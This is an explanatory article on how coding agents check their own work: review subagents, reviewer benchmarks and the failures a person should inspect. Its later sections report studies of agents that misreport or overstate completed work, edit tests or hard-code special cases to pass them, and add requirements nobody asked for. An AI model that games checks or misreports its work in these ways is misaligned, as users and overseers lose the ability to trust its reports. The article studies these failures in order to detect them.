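Osmani thinks loops may be the future of programming but remains sceptical. A loop that runs unattended makes mistakes with nobody watching, and its report that the work is "done" is still "a claim and not a proof". The programmer understands less of the code as the loop writes more of it.

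### Cost, spending limits and sandboxing

Unattended runs can be expensive because every extra turn uses tokens. A five-minute loop starts up to 288 times a day, even if nothing has changed. Anthropic advises matching the interval to how often the work changes, using cheaper models for simple tasks and trying a large job on a small part first. Ordinary scripts should do any step that needs no judgment. The extra turns caused by the `/goal` evaluator can add a lot to the cost, though the evaluator itself adds little because it uses a small model.

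There is no default spending limit on a goal, according to a guide by cfpperche. A clause such as "or stop after 15 turns" helps, but it depends on the evaluator noticing that the limit has passed. Claude Code can enforce stricter limits when the user starts it from a script with the `-p` option:

```bash
claude -p "/goal make check exits 0, with its output shown" \
  --max-turns 30 --max-budget-usd 5
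```

This run stops after 30 turns or about five dollars, whichever comes first. Khatri capped each Claude run in the experiment at six dollars. During an interactive session, entering `/goal` by itself shows the turns and tokens used so far. These totals reset when the user resumes an old session, so they can understate the cost of the whole job.

Permissions are another problem for unattended work. Setting a goal doesn't change them, so Claude may stop at the first command that needs approval and wait until the user returns. The user can approve specific commands in advance or turn on auto mode, in which a separate model blocks commands that look risky. Cherny wrote that for long tasks he either uses a mode that never asks for permission or runs Claude in a sandbox and skips permission checks. The sandbox limits the files and network addresses that Claude's commands can reach.

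Anthropic notes that hook commands run outside Claude Code's built-in sandbox, so a Stop hook that runs `make check` executes code Claude has just written without that protection. For a long run, it is safer to put the whole session in a container or virtual machine, which separates it from the rest of the computer. Khatri's setup is a useful model because the machine had no passwords or access keys, its connection to GitHub was blocked and the command for publishing code was disabled, so a bad run could damage only its own copy of the project.

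## Having a second agent review the work

A Stop hook can require every test to pass, but the tests may not cover everything the user asked for. For very long tasks, Cherny suggests in his January thread having a second agent verify the work at the end. Anthropic distinguishes this review from the feedback loop, which runs as many times as needed during the task. The review comes after the first agent treats the work as finished. A fresh instance of the model reads the diff (the lines added and removed) and the criteria, but not the conversation that led to the change.

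Suppose the user asks Claude to stop people signing up twice with the same email address. Early in the session, Claude assumes that the database already rejects duplicates, so it only adds an error message to the form. A reviewer that hasn't seen the conversation has to check for itself whether anything rejects duplicates, and may find that nothing does.

A second agent's fresh start helps less when the request is unclear. For example, the user may want one account per person, but both agents may treat `Ana@example.com` and `ana@example.com` as different addresses. Another review by the same model could easily miss this too. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 review 20 patches twice in separate sessions for *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, and it reached the same verdict on every patch. Repeating a review with the same model and instructions may therefore add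 little, though a sample of 20 can't rule out that as many as one verdict in six would change.

### Running a review

The quickest way to get a review is to type `/code-review`, a skill that comes with Claude Code. It starts a subagent that looks for bugs in the current diff and returns its findings to the session. Members of the Claude Code team use it in their daily work, along with `/simplify` and `/verify`.

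To compare a change with a plan, Anthropic advises users to write the review prompt themselves. The prompt should name the work, the plan and what counts as a finding. For the sign-up change, it might be:

> Use a subagent to review the uncommitted changes against `plan.md`. Give it the diff, the plan and my original request, but not your explanation of the change. A finding is a requirement the code doesn't meet, or an input a customer could type that gives the wrong result. For each finding, give the file and line, the input, and what happened when the reviewer ran it. List anything else under "Optional", one line each. If there are no findings, say so. The reviewer must not edit files.

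The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Run the tests first, so that the reviewer can concentrate on faults they miss.
2. Give the reviewer the request, the plan, the diff and the test command. The first agent writes the subagent's instructions and could slip its own assumptions into them. Putting the criteria in a file before the work starts reduces that risk, and opening a new session by hand removes the first agent from the exchange.
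3. Define a finding, as the prompt above does.
4. Have the first agent reproduce each finding, ideally as a failing test, before it changes anything. If it can't, it should explain why and leave the code alone.
5. Run the tests again and have a new subagent review the fixes.
6. Stop when a review returns no findings that meet the definition. If some remain after two rounds, the user should decide what to do about them.

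The subagent's findings go straight to the session that wrote the code, so the user doesn't have to copy them across. But later rounds of review may be less reliable. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 2,269 real review tasks with several rounds each, reports high rates of both missed defects and false alarms.

The definition of a finding also gives the agents a reason to stop. Anthropic warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps "will usually report some, even when the work is sound". An agent that acts on all of them will over-engineer the code, adding layers of abstraction, defensive code and tests for cases that can't happen. A reviewer might propose a general system for plugging in different email validators when the sign-up form needs only one. Anthropic recommends limiting findings to gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements, and treating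 everything else as optional.

### Choosing a reviewer

| Reviewer | Where it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Subagent, such as `/code-review` | A substantial change, before the user commits it | It may share the first agent's misunderstandings |
| Model from a different family | Work where a missed fault would be expensive | It needs a second tool, and another company receives the code |
| Grader with a written rubric | Long builds, and work with several qualities to judge | Someone has to write the rubric and tune the grader |
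| Automatic review of every pull request | Teams whose members may forget to ask | Every change costs money and produces comments to read |

A model from another company may make different mistakes because it was trained differently, but there is little evidence for this. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, Qwen's web applications improved when Sonnet tested them, but Sonnet was also a much better tester, which may explain the whole improvement.

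A rubric lists the qualities to judge and the standard for each. Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents, has a beta feature that gives the rubric to a separate grader and automatically sends failed work back to the agent. A rubric suits work that can be good in one respect and bad in another, such as a page that looks good but is hard to use. For a small bug fix, a list of requirements is enough.

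Anthropic offers Code Review, a service in which several agents review pull requests in the projects a team selects. It was still a research preview in July. The programmer can fix a reported problem by hand or, if GitHub Actions is set up, reply to the finding with `@claude` to have Claude fix it.

### Separate evaluators in long builds

*Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes Anthropic's experiments with a separate evaluator. Rajasekaran had noticed that agents confidently praise their own work even when it is obviously mediocre. A separate evaluator also tends to be generous, but making it sceptical was much easier than making an agent critical of its own work.

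The experiments began with web design. One agent built a page, and an evaluator tried it in a browser, scored it and wrote a critique for the next attempt. The rubric covered design quality, originality, craft and functionality, with more weight on the first two because Claude already did well on the others. Rajasekaran also gave the evaluator examples with detailed scores, which kept its standards from drifting.

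Each page went through 5 to 15 rounds, and a full run took up to four hours. Scores generally rose and then levelled off, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one. Telling the agents in the rubric that the best designs are "museum quality" made the pages look more alike.

For complete applications, Rajasekaran added a planner, which expanded a request of a few sentences into a full specification. Before each stage of the build, the coding agent and the evaluator agreed on written criteria for completing it. The level editor stage of a video game maker had 27 criteria. The evaluator then used the running application and failed the stage if any score fell below a fixed threshold.

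Rajasekaran compared this system with a single agent, using Claude Opus 4.5 for both. The single agent's game maker looked finished, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The full system produced a playable game at more than 20 times the cost. The comparison doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed, because the planner had also given the coding agent a far more detailed specification. A single run of each system is also weak evidence of how often the full system would do better.

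The evaluator took several rounds of tuning. In early runs, it found real problems, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for judgments that seemed wrong and rewrote its prompt to address them. It still missed some layout problems and bugs in features it hadn't explored thoroughly.

With the newer Claude Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran dropped the separate stages and evaluated the work only at the end of the build. Building a music production program took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and that the record button switched on without recording anything. But on easier tasks, the new model did well enough alone that the evaluator was a waste of money. Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost when the current model can't do the task reliably by itself. Anthropic has released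 stronger models since March, so fewer tasks probably need an evaluator now.

### How many defects reviewers find

Shen and colleagues tested reviewers on 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django. All 90 had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The researchers classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct, using stricter tests and a later recheck of every patch. Claude Code reviewed each patch in a fresh session with the original issue and the project's code. It could run commands and write its own tests, but it had no internet access. The researchers varied the model and its effort setting, which controls how much work it does before answering.

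| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 67% | 6% | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 47% | 6% | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 45% | 6% | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 65% | 6% | $0.023 |
| Sonnet 5.5, medium | 60% | 9% | $0.027 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 49% | 9% | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 78% | 6% | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5, medium | 64% | 20% | $0.004 |
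| Haiku 5.5, high | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |

Even the best reviewer accepted 45 percent of the wrong patches. Opus did almost no better at high effort than at medium, so medium is a sensible setting for it. Sonnet and Haiku caught noticeably more wrong patches at high effort, and Haiku still cost less than a cent per review.

About 17 percent of the Django patches that pass the benchmark's tests fail the stricter ones. At that rate, Opus at medium effort would reject about 14 of every 100 patches, including five correct ones. The share of accepted patches that are correct would rise from 83 to 91 percent, a useful improvement for ten cents a patch. About eight wrong patches would still get through, and other checks would have to catch them.

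These figures may make the reviewers look worse than they are. A language model classified 32 of the 55 wrong patches as failing a test for something the issue didn't specify, so accepting those patches may have been reasonable. Opus at high effort still accepted eight of the other 23, but 23 patches are too few to show that more effort helps.

The reviewers often noticed a defect and approved the patch anyway, as Rajasekaran's evaluator had done. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the comments described the defect that made it wrong. The "Optional" list is therefore worth reading even when a review reports no findings.

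Most of the false alarms also described real defects. Of the 27 rejections of correct patches, 18 described a defect that the developers' own fix shared, and five described one outside the scope of the issue. Only one described a defect that didn't exist. Language models made these classifications and no person checked them, but they fit Anthropic's warning, because acting on the complaints would have enlarged the change beyond what the issue asked for.

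Reviewers find fewer defects when nobody has told them what the code is supposed to fix. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) collected 174 pull requests from 11 Python projects. Each had introduced a bug that someone later reported, and the reviewers had to find that bug without seeing the report. The best reviewer found about a third of the bugs. Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, found 8.1 percent, although the language models judging the reviews rated 78 percent of its comments as useful. A team could easily be satisfied with a reviewer like that while it missed nearly all the serious problems.

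The two best systems used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, which are older than the models Shen and colleagues tested, so current reviewers may do better. The bugs were also hard to spot, since each had already reached a published project. In both systems, the model criticised and revised its own review before submitting it, a step that improved detection for all four models in the study. The two systems found almost half of the most severe bugs. Pereira and colleagues recommend using AI reviewers to assist human reviewers, not to decide which changes to merge.

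### Preference for their own work

A fresh agent running the same model may still prefer the kind of work it would have produced itself. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example of poor self-assessment from an earlier round of tests. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with such a low token limit that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, though its own setup had caused them. If asked whether the report was sound, it might well have answered yes.

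Choosing a stronger model may not solve the problem. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability didn't reduce this preference and could make it worse. But the size of the effect seems to vary. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) found that models judging stories only slightly favoured those written by models from their own family.

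Stories and research reports leave more room for taste than a bug fix does. If a reviewer has to show an input that produces the wrong result, its preferences matter less, because anyone can run the code on that input. A reviewer from another model family is probably most useful for work that can't be tested this way, such as documentation or the look of a page.

### "Pretty much every bug"

At a conference in June 2026, Cherny said that a team of Claude instances with distinct personas reviews Anthropic's pull requests. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’* that Cherny said this review catches "pretty much every bug" but uses a lot of tokens. A person still approves each change. Lichtenberg gives no count of the bugs caught or missed, and remarks that the claim depends heavily on the words "pretty much".

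The measured reviewers fell far short of that. The best caught 55 percent of the wrong patches in one study and about a third of the known bugs in the other. These reviewers were also much simpler than Anthropic's system. Shen and colleagues used one reviewer at a time, for 12 cents or less, and a group of reviewers that costs far more should find more.

But adding reviewers helps less than their separate results suggest. Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort rejected 27. If their misses had been unrelated, the two together would have rejected about 42, but they rejected only 34 because they tended to miss the same patches. Reviewers with different instructions might share fewer misses, for example if one looks only at security and another only at the database. Shen and colleagues plan to study groups of reviewers but haven't yet reported results.

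Cherny may also be describing only the bugs his colleagues know about, which are the ones the review reports and the ones users run into later. That would leave out bugs nobody has noticed, so his statement could be honest and still overstate the share of bugs the system finds.

A team can test its reviewer on known bugs, as Pereira and colleagues did. It could collect 20 old pull requests that later needed a bug fix and 20 that have caused no trouble. For each one, it should make a copy of the project whose history ends at that pull request, so that the reviewer can't find the later fix. The team can then count how many of the known bugs the reviewer finds and how often it objects to changes that worked.

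## How self-checking goes wrong and what a person should inspect

Some faulty work gets past both the tests and the reviewers, so a person still has to decide whether to accept it. That person often has little evidence beyond the agent's closing report. The report may be wrong because the agent ran no check, or because the check covered less than the agent said it did. The agent may also have weakened the check or written code just to pass it. Sometimes the work passes every check without any such gaming but still isn't what the user asked for.

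### How often agents misreport their work

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' reports with records of what the agents did. The researchers randomly picked 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions from public projects whose developers had agreed to log them. They took one report from each session where they could, and had 435 after removing those that didn't fit the study. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the conversation and commands that came before it, and another checked those judgments. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or didn't fully support it.

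The researchers found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the 435 reports, or about 37 percent. Of those reports, 62 contained one, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more. The reports contained nearly six checkable claims on average, and the study's figures imply that about four in five of the claims were faithful. The true share of faulty reports could be somewhat higher, because the researchers couldn't settle every claim. The developers were also early adopters working on public code, so other users may see a different rate.

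To learn what kinds of claims go wrong, the researchers studied a separate set of cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem. In 69.3 percent of the 339 claims they could classify, the agent had overstated its success. Smaller groups involved a misreported number or check result, a faulty technical explanation, or work credited to the wrong file or version.

Each challenged case took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, though half took three or fewer turns. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40 percent of their messages in these exchanges, versus 18 percent in other sessions. These figures cover only the false claims that a user noticed.

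The challenged cases came from a larger collection in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to search 20,574 real sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. Of the 16,118 episodes that passed a second check, 22.58 percent involved inaccurate self-reporting. That is a share of the complaints, so it doesn't show how many sessions contained a false report. Complaints became less common between September 2024 and April 2026, but the share about inaccurate reports grew. The logs show a resolution in only 9.33 percent of the episodes, and in 91.49 percent of those resolved episodes the user had to correct the agent explicitly.

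A second model can catch many of these claims. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra. It reads a report and the records that precede it, picks out the checkable claims, compares each one with the records, and gives a verdict with its evidence. The researchers compared FaithDetector with the same model given the same material and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

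| Method | Unfaithful claims found | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 87% | 91% |
| Plain question | 60% | 79% |

In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with infinite scrolling, but the page had a "Load more" button. FaithDetector detected the mismatch, but asking the plain question did not reveal it. The researchers warn that their labels may share errors with the detector, so its real accuracy could be lower. Asking the plain question is still worthwhile, because it takes one line of typing and catches three in five false claims. Anyone can ask it in a fresh session that has access to the transcript.

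### The agent ran no check

An agent that has made a sensible edit has good reason to expect a certain result, and it may report that result without having seen it.

Yang and colleagues introduce the problem with a case in which a user's server kept failing because its database was missing tables. The agent added calls to a routine that sets up the tables and wrote that "this ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program need them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent reread the routine only after the user objected. It found that the routine discarded every piece of SQL, the code that creates the tables, because each piece began with a comment.

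A routine like this would have the same fault:

```python
for command in schema.split(";"):
    if command.strip().startswith("--"):
        continue
    database.execute(command)
```

Two hyphens start a comment in SQL, so the second and third lines are meant to skip comments. But if there is a comment above each command, the routine skips the command too, then finishes without an error and creates nothing. The agent had made the edit it described, and a person reading only that edit would probably have believed the agent. Listing the tables after a restart would have revealed the bug. With an SQLite database, that takes one command, `sqlite3 app.db ".tables"`, which would have printed nothing.

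An agent can also start a check that never reaches the tests. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes an agent fixing a bug in Django with the small model Devstral Small 2. The agent's edit to the function `call_command` used a name that the file hadn't imported. The program that runs Django's tests needs the same function, so it crashed before reaching either of the two tests that the agent had to pass. The agent still claimed to have fixed the bug.

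Complete inventions seem to be uncommon. In 3.8 percent of the claims in Yang and colleagues' challenged cases, the agent misstated whether or when it had done something, or what that action had changed. Unsupported claims of completion are more frequent. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build, extend and tune other AI agents from written requirements. In 6 of 42 reports on new builds and 3 of 19 reports on tuning, the coding agent claimed to have completed something, but its own records contradicted the claim. This didn't happen in any report where the agent admitted a partial failure. A report that lists what didn't work may therefore deserve more trust than one that lists only successes, although nine cases are too few to be sure.

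The usual sign of this failure is a sentence about what the code will do, such as "this ensures" or "users will now see", with no command or output beside it. If the agent ran tests, the output should include the number that passed. A Stop hook can run the tests automatically, so the person doesn't have to rely on the agent's account.

### The check covered less than the agent claimed

More often, the agent runs a real check and then claims more than the check can support. Yang and colleagues found three forms of this overclaiming among the challenged claims.

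In 110 claims, the agent had finished only part of the job. One user wanted a dropdown list instead of a text field. The agent changed one form, ran the build successfully and reported, "All changes are in place." Separate controls for adding and editing entries on the same page still used text fields.

In 71 claims, the code didn't handle a condition that the agent said it would. For example, an agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. The search page always asked for 100 results, so the new default had no effect there.

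In 56 claims, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof that a feature worked. One agent tested whether a rebuilt plugin would start, using a stand-in for the program that normally loads it. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally. When the user tried it in the real program, it hung.

A check may also test the wrong version of the code. After pushing a fix, one agent reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had passed for the previous version, and the new one hadn't started yet.

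Even a test that developers wrote for the exact bug can pass for the wrong reason. Programs often hold output back for a moment before sending it on, and a call to `flush` is supposed to send it immediately. In Django's issue 13516, calling `flush` on the object that handles a command's output had no effect. The test for the fix works roughly like this:

```python
out.write("Working...")
out.flush()
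out.write("OK")
assert underlying_flush.called
```

The last line checks whether anything has triggered a real flush. In Gao's experiment, agents running the model Qwen3-Coder-30B changed `write` so that it flushed after every piece of text. They left `flush` as it was, so calling it still did nothing. The test passed because the two calls to `write` had triggered the real flush, and the agents claimed a fix. The patch also caused errors with output objects that can write but can't flush, which had worked before.

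Gao exposed the fault by clearing the record after the first write:

```python
out.write("Working...")
underlying_flush.reset_mock()
out.flush()
assert underlying_flush.called
```

Now only the call to `flush` can satisfy the last line, and the patch fails. Gao studied 31 repair tasks with two fairly small models and doesn't estimate how often this happens. The case is still useful because a user could have noticed the problem without running anything. The request was about `flush`, but the agent had changed only `write`.

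Warning signs in a report are broad words such as "all", "every" or "now works" next to a narrow check. The user can ask the agent to name the version it tested, the conditions it tried and what it hasn't yet tried. In an accurate report on the plugin, the agent would have given the result with the stand-in and said that nobody had yet tried the plugin in the real program, so the user would have known to test that next.

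### The agent weakened the check or fitted the code to it

An agent told to make the tests pass can sometimes do so without solving the problem. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on how to reward coding agents, distinguishes two ways of doing this. "Test-oracle tampering" means changing whatever determines whether the work passes, such as a test, an expected output or a rule about which tests to skip. "Visible-test overfitting" means writing code that works for the tests the agent can see but not for other inputs.

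Researchers measure this behaviour with tasks that nobody can pass honestly. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They told the agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that a task counted as accepted only when all the tests passed. An agent could therefore pass all five tests only by changing the contradictory one or writing code that broke the specification. They ran each model 120 times.

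| Model | Runs with a dishonest pass | Of these, edited the test | Of these, clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 (65%) | 9 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 (69%) | 18 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 (69%) | 0 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 (86%) | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 (100%) | 0 | 0 |

The two Claude models reported the contradiction in 238 of their 240 runs. The other models nearly always recognised it too, according to two language models that read their reasoning. But they clearly explained it to the user in only 30 percent of the runs with a dishonest pass. Many reported only that all the tests passed, which was true.

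Claude's rate of zero in Ozer and Nti's study doesn't hold everywhere. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) gave three Claude models programming problems with an altered or contradictory test. Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 tasks (21.7 percent), each time by treating the input in the faulty test as a special case. The rates for Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 were 2.8 and 1.7 percent. None of the models left an edited test behind. The instructions probably explain part of the difference between the studies, because Ozer and Nti told their agents to follow the specification and not to touch the tests, whereas Ghosh allowed changes to them. The studies also used different problems.

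These percentages are a poor guide to everyday work, where most tests are right and an honest solution exists. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026), four coding agents given ordinary tasks in small web projects passed an average of 98.2 percent of the hidden tests. Code that worked only for a few known inputs would be very unlikely to pass that many.

Agents are more likely to fit their code to the examples they see when the task is hard and the examples are few. In AgentSWE, Wang and colleagues gave the coding agents two sample cases for each new build and kept six others hidden. Eleven builds scored at least 90 out of 100 on the samples, but they averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. In one of them, the agent had written the two sample cases directly into the code. When the task was to add features to an existing program, the agents fitted their code to the samples in 13 of the 33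 runs that produced a result. A user who supplies two examples and no other check may get a program that passes both but fails on other inputs.

A hook that protects the test files stops only the rarer form of this behaviour. In Ozer and Nti's study, the agents edited the test in 27 of the 467 runs with a dishonest pass and changed the program in the other 440. So the program is also worth checking for a branch that handles a single input, especially one that appears in a test. Trying a few inputs that the agent hasn't seen is even easier.

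The cheapest remedy is an instruction. Ozer and Nti ran their tasks again with a short statement that the specification takes priority over any test that contradicts it. The dishonest passes disappeared in all 280 runs. Two of the seven models had never cheated in the first place, but the other five accounted for 200 of those runs. A user could write:

> If a test contradicts my request, follow the request. Leave that test failing and tell me about the conflict. I will accept that as a finished job.

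Ghosh got similar results with one sentence. Sonnet had cheated on 22 of 60 tasks, but it cheated on only one when Ghosh told it not to treat test inputs as special cases. Even the sentence "This session is recorded" cut the number to six.

Asking for a report also helps. In the visible text of their sessions, Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52 special cases. When Ghosh then asked what they had changed, why, and whether the user should know anything else, they disclosed the special case every time, as did Haiku. This may not work with every model. In Ozer and Nti's study, Gemini's agents submitted a report after each of their 120 dishonest passes, but never clearly explained the conflict.

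### The work passes but isn't what the user asked for

Sometimes the agent runs a sound check and reports it accurately, but has misunderstood the request. If it also wrote the tests, they may contain the same misunderstanding. Of the complaints Tang and colleagues collected, 26.95 percent were about an agent misreading what the developer wanted. In 44 percent of those, the developer had left an important detail out of the request. One developer asked for pagination, meaning numbered pages to click through, and the agent built a list that kept loading as the user scrolled. A larger share, 38.33 percent, involved an agent breaking an explicit instruction.

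An agent may also add a requirement. In one part of the experiment, Dhuri gave the agents a one-page file of project rules. One rule was that any operation a caller might repeat, such as a payment, must require an idempotency key, a label that lets the server recognise a repeated request. Another was to implement exactly what each task specified. OpenAI's Codex applied the first rule to parts of the program where the task hadn't mentioned a key. Its own tests sent the key and passed, but the hidden tests didn't send one, so the server refused their requests.

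Codex's average score on the hidden tests fell from 99.0 percent without the rules to 67.7 percent with them. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules, it reported the task complete and all tests passing while more than half of the hidden tests failed. Dhuri audited 504 steps by the four agents, including 440 in which they claimed that tests passed, and found no other case like this. The 11 steps came from four projects, because an error in the first step of a project carried over into the later ones. Dhuri accepts that Codex's reading of the rules was defensible. In each of the four projects, Codex had mentioned the new requirement in its first report, so a user who knew that callers don't send a key could have stopped it then.

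Maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts, may also reject work that does what the user asked. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers review 296 pull requests that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human developers that the projects had merged, without knowing which changes agents had written.

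The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human-written changes, so some of their decisions were a matter of taste. Even after adjusting for this, METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agents' changes that pass the tests. They rejected some changes over style or the project's standards, and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem.

The maintainers judged a first attempt, and the agent could not respond to comments as a human developer would. METR thinks better prompts could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and its main advantage over the older Claude Opus 4 was better code quality. The maintainers had instructions to ignore missing tests, which favored the agents.

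FrontierCode, a newer benchmark that the AI company Cognition published in June, includes maintainers' standards in its scoring. According to AI Beat (2026), more than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours writing its tasks, along with rubrics that cover more than whether the tests pass. On the main set of tasks, Claude Fable 5 scored 46.3 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 34.3 percent and GPT-5.5 25.5 percent, according to Anthropic documentation cited by Digital Applied (2026). These scores aren't comparable with METR's, and the models are several months old, but the results suggest that models still passed tests more often than they produced acceptable work as of June.

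A sign of this failure is anything in the report or the diff that the user doesn't remember asking for. The user can ask Claude to list everything it added without being asked and every place where the request could have meant something else. Comparing that list with the original request is quicker than reading all the code. To check whether the change meets a maintainer's standards, the user can compare it with similar code already in the project.

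### What to ask to see before accepting the work

Most of these failures leave traces that a person can find in a few minutes. The user can ask for them in one message:

> Before I accept this, show me:
> 1. Each check you ran after your last edit, with the command, the end of its output and the exit code.
> 2. Every change to a test, an expected result or the list of skipped tests, with your reason.
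> 3. A screenshot of each screen you changed, including any error message.
> 4. The conditions you haven't tested, and any input the code treats as a special case.

Anthropic points out that reading such evidence is faster than repeating the check, and that it works for sessions nobody watched.

| Evidence | What to look for |
|---|---|
| The command and its output | The run tested the version the user will receive, and the number of tests is the expected one |
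| The change to any test | Each new expected value follows from the request, and no test has disappeared |
| The screenshot | It shows the state in question, such as the form after someone enters a bad address |
| The conditions not tested | None of them is something that real users will often do |

For the sign-up form, Claude's answer might be:

> `make check` exited 0 after my last edit, with 6 tests passed and none skipped. I changed no tests. I submitted the form with `ana@.com` and it showed an error (screenshot attached). I haven't tested addresses that contain spaces or accented letters. The code has no special cases.

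The fourth item is the useful one here because a user who sees "spaces" in the list can ask for a seventh test, which will expose the bug that the first six miss. If Claude claims to have tested every condition, the user should ask what it tried.

Yang and colleagues advise reviewers to concentrate on the claims that decide what they merge, deploy or build on. A wrong file count in a report may do no harm, but a false claim that a security fix is live could leave a service exposed, so the version number is worth checking on the server itself.

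A person can check the exit code, the test changes and the screenshot without knowing much about the subject, but judging which untested conditions matter takes more knowledge. Dogan could judge Claude Code's orchestrator after working on the problem herself for a year. Someone new to the field, given the same program and report, might not have known which gaps mattered. That person needs a case with a known answer, such as the one Noam Brown had for always folding, or help from someone who knows the field.

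## How much self-checking improves the result

Whether Cherny's figure of two to three times better is possible depends on how quality is defined, and he didn't define it. Without any tests, the original repair agent in ExecCritic resolved 61 percent of its tasks. That rate can't double, since a perfect agent would resolve only 1.6 times as many. But the failure rate could fall from 39 percent to a half or a third of that, which would be a two- or threefold improvement by that measure and would raise the resolve rate to about 80 or 87 percent.

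By contrast, an agent that starts with a 10 percent success rate could triple its successes and still fail on 70 percent of its tasks, which would cut its failures by less than a quarter. Cherny may also have meant something that benchmarks rarely measure, such as how many corrections he has to type before he accepts the work.

### Agents that couldn't run code

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the claim most directly in *To Run or Not to Run*. They found that agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task in 7,745 public records of work on SWE-bench tasks, then measured what happened when agents couldn't run tests.

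The experiment used three agents: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2, and the open-source OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much weaker model. Each agent attempted 200 bug fixes once under each of five rules, for 3,000 runs in all. Half the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and half from SWE-bench Lite, a similar set of 300 tasks.

Under the strictest rule, the prompt told the agent not to run tests or project scripts, and the researchers didn't install the libraries the project needed. The agent could still read and search the code. A second rule allowed one test run, and a third allowed three. A fourth let the agent run anything but reminded it that each run had a cost, and the last set no limit. The table averages the results from the two sets of tasks.

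| Agent | No execution | One test run | Three test runs | Cost reminder | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 63.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% | 65.0% | 65.5% |
| Codex | 73.5% | 70.0% | 71.0% | 71.0% | 74.0% |
| OpenCode | 10.0% | 15.5% | 9.0% | 11.0% | 10.0% |

Unlimited execution reduced Claude Code's failures from 73 to 69 of the 200 tasks, and Codex's from 53 to 52. Halving Claude Code's failures would have brought them down to about 36.

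None of the differences between no execution and no limit was statistically significant, but that doesn't prove that execution made no difference. The researchers also tested whether the two rules had resolve rates within five percentage points of each other, and only one of the six comparisons, Codex on SWE-bench Verified, was precise enough to show that they did. Claude Code could have gained a few points from execution, too small a gain to confirm with 200 tasks.

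Claude Code also didn't always follow the strictest rule. It tried to run tests about 0.8 times per task, and about half of those attempts produced a usable result. The researchers therefore repeated the SWE-bench Verified tasks with the test commands blocked. Claude Code resolved 63 of the 100 tasks, compared with 67 with no limit.

The savings were much larger than the losses. Claude Code used about 66,000 tokens and nine minutes per task without execution, compared with about 163,000 tokens and 19 minutes with no limit on execution. Codex saved only about 7 percent of its tokens, because it already used several times as many as Claude Code before running anything.

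Lin and colleagues give two explanations for the small gap. The first is that the agents could find the bug by reading. In the tasks that Claude Code resolved under both rules, it edited a correct file 97 percent of the time with execution and 98 percent without. It ran code 164 times to reproduce the bugs in those tasks, but 84 of those runs gave no information about where to look. For example, some failed because a library was missing, and others showed only that all tests had passed.

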